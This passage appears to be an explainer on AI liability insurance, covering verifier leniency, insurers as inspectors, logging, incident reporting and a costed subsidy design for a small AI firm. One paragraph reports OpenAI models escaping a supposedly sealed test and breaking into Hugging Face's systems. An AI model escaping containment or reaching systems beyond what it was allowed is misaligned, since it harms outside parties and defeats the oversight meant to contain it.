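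Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and developers can shop for the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose who would rate their securities. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but recognizing leniency would require the technical expertise it had hoped to get from verifiers.

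Some proposals address part of this conflict. An Ohio bill would bar a verifier's staff from owning shares in the companies they check, but those companies would still be the verifier's customers. The bill would also presume that a verified company was not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked for. Weil warns that such protection encourages companies to do only what verification requires. The protection would also leave insurers with fewer claims to pay, giving them less reason to look for dangers the verifier had missed.

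Weil would give the job to insurers, because an insurer that approves a dangerous company has to pay for the accident. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this works because the people an appliance might hurt are usually the ones who buy it. But much of the harm from AI could fall on people who never bought it.

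Insurers may inspect carelessly even when their own money is at risk, as cyber insurance showed. Some AI policies come from specialists such as Armilla, which sells cover backed by other insurers. Such a specialist has a strong reason to assess risk accurately only if its income depends on later claims. When a disaster would cost more than an insurer owns, the insurer is judgment-proof too. Weil accepts this and would make insurers publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

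Whoever inspects the company needs logs of what its AI did, such as the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the version of the model. To find out whether the developer or the deployer caused a failure, an investigator might also give the same instructions to the model without the deployer's software. A subsidized policy could require the policyholder to keep such logs, but a developer outside the contract wouldn't have to share its own.

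In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed to provide one.

Incident reports could help insurers learn from failures outside their own policies. CSIS proposes a voluntary, anonymous system for routine incidents and a compulsory one for severe incidents in areas such as healthcare. The voluntary system would copy the aviation reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them limited protection from penalties. Compulsory reporting matters for severe incidents because a company facing a large lawsuit has the most to lose by volunteering what happened.

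### A design for a small AI company

A subsidy for the firm with $10 million in assets could combine several of these parts. The government would give the firm $800,000 a year towards insurance, provided it passed independent safety tests. The policy would have a $5 million deductible, the insurer would share its claims data, and the subsidy would end after five years.

Under a fixed-sum subsidy, the firm would keep all of any discount it earned. If it expanded, it would also pay the full premium on each extra use of its AI, provided that the insurer charged by use. Weil points to workers' compensation insurance, where the insurer bases the premium on an estimate of the year's payroll and corrects it afterwards. An AI insurer could similarly estimate how much a company will use a model, then correct the premium using the company's records.

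The main objection is that no single sum suits every company. A grant of $800,000 would exceed a smaller company's premium, removing its reason to seek a discount. A grant that grew with current use would pay the company to expand. Officials could base the amount on the company's size in an earlier year, but a fast-growing startup might then get almost nothing. Even a well-chosen grant would sustain some companies that cost society more than they earn.

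A deductible equal to half of the firm's assets is small enough for the firm to pay, but it reduces the discount needed only slightly, from 20% to 18%. A company could avoid most of the deductible by putting its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets. To prevent this, the insurer could count the parent company's assets or collect the deductible in advance, but doing the latter would tie up cash that a startup might otherwise spend on safety.

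**Tested safeguards.** Making the grant depend on tests gives the firm a reason to be careful even if the insurer offers no discount. The safety work reduces the expected cost of the deductible by $50,000 a year, so the threat of losing the grant has to provide the other $350,000 of the incentive. With $800,000 at stake, the tests need only about a 44% chance of catching a firm that skipped the work. This also works for a judgment-proof firm, because it loses the grant before any accident.

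Firms may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Changing the tests often would make this harder, but honest firms would then have to keep adjusting to new requirements. To avoid lenient testing, the government could choose the verifiers and pay them from the subsidy budget. It would still need enough expertise to tell whether they were doing a good job.

**Shared claims data.** The best precedent is a project that American anesthesiologists and their insurers began after malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s. They pooled records of claims and used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say that many people consider the project a major cause, but better equipment and training could also explain part of the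 improvement.

AI claims data may be out of date by the time they affect prices, which can take more than a year. Insurers may also resist sharing the data, because knowing things their rivals don't helps them compete. A government could subsidize only policies from insurers that report claims promptly, but some insurers might then leave the program, and buyers would have fewer policies to choose from.

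A subsidy with an end date could support the market while insurers learn to price AI, but governments find such support hard to withdraw, as the US flood discounts and terrorism backstop show. Giving each company its own five-year limit, as China's scheme does, would at least mean that recipients didn't all have reason to lobby for an extension at the same time. A company might still start a new subsidiary to qualify again.

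Another problem with the whole design is that the small firm may not want the insurance. With the grant, being insured and careful would cost it about $600,000 a year, including the safety work and the expected cost of the deductible. Going uninsured and skipping the safety work would cost it only $200,000 a year on average. The firm would therefore buy the policy only if insurance was worth another $400,000 a year to it. It might be, since CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. Otherwise the law would have to require cover, as Weil proposes for developers. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends requiring it for certain uses of AI.

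### Paying for safety directly

The government could instead subsidize the safety work directly. An uninsured firm with $10 million in assets gains $100,000 a year from the work, so a payment of just over $300,000 would persuade the firm to do it. That costs less than half as much as the $800,000 insurance grant and prevents the same $1 million of expected losses.

Direct payment doesn't compensate the victims of accidents that still happen. If the firm has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss and only $10 million to pay for it, an average of $900,000 a year in losses would go uncompensated. Direct payment is better for preventing accidents as cheaply as possible, but the insurance grant is better if the main aim is to compensate victims.

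Direct payment also requires officials to choose which work to fund. They might pay for tests that a company would have run anyway, or overlook a cheap precaution that only its engineers know about. A well-informed insurer can reward any precaution that reduces claims, but this advantage is mostly theoretical as long as insurers know little about AI risk. Funding for testing methods could help both insurers and officials.

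Incident data might achieve even more, because every insurer could use them. CSIS considers the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and would build it first, partly because Congress can't set a backstop at a sensible level without knowing the size of the losses. Giving 1,000 firms $800,000 each would cost $800 million a year. If better data led insurers to raise their discount for the safety work from 10% to 20%, the discount would cover the cost of the work at any fully insured firm, without a premium subsidy.

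Insurers might instead use the data only to avoid risky industries, or keep competing on price. A database also wouldn't help a company that can't afford insurance. But a government could test this approach on a small scale by giving some insurers detailed incident data and seeing whether their discounts began to reflect safety.
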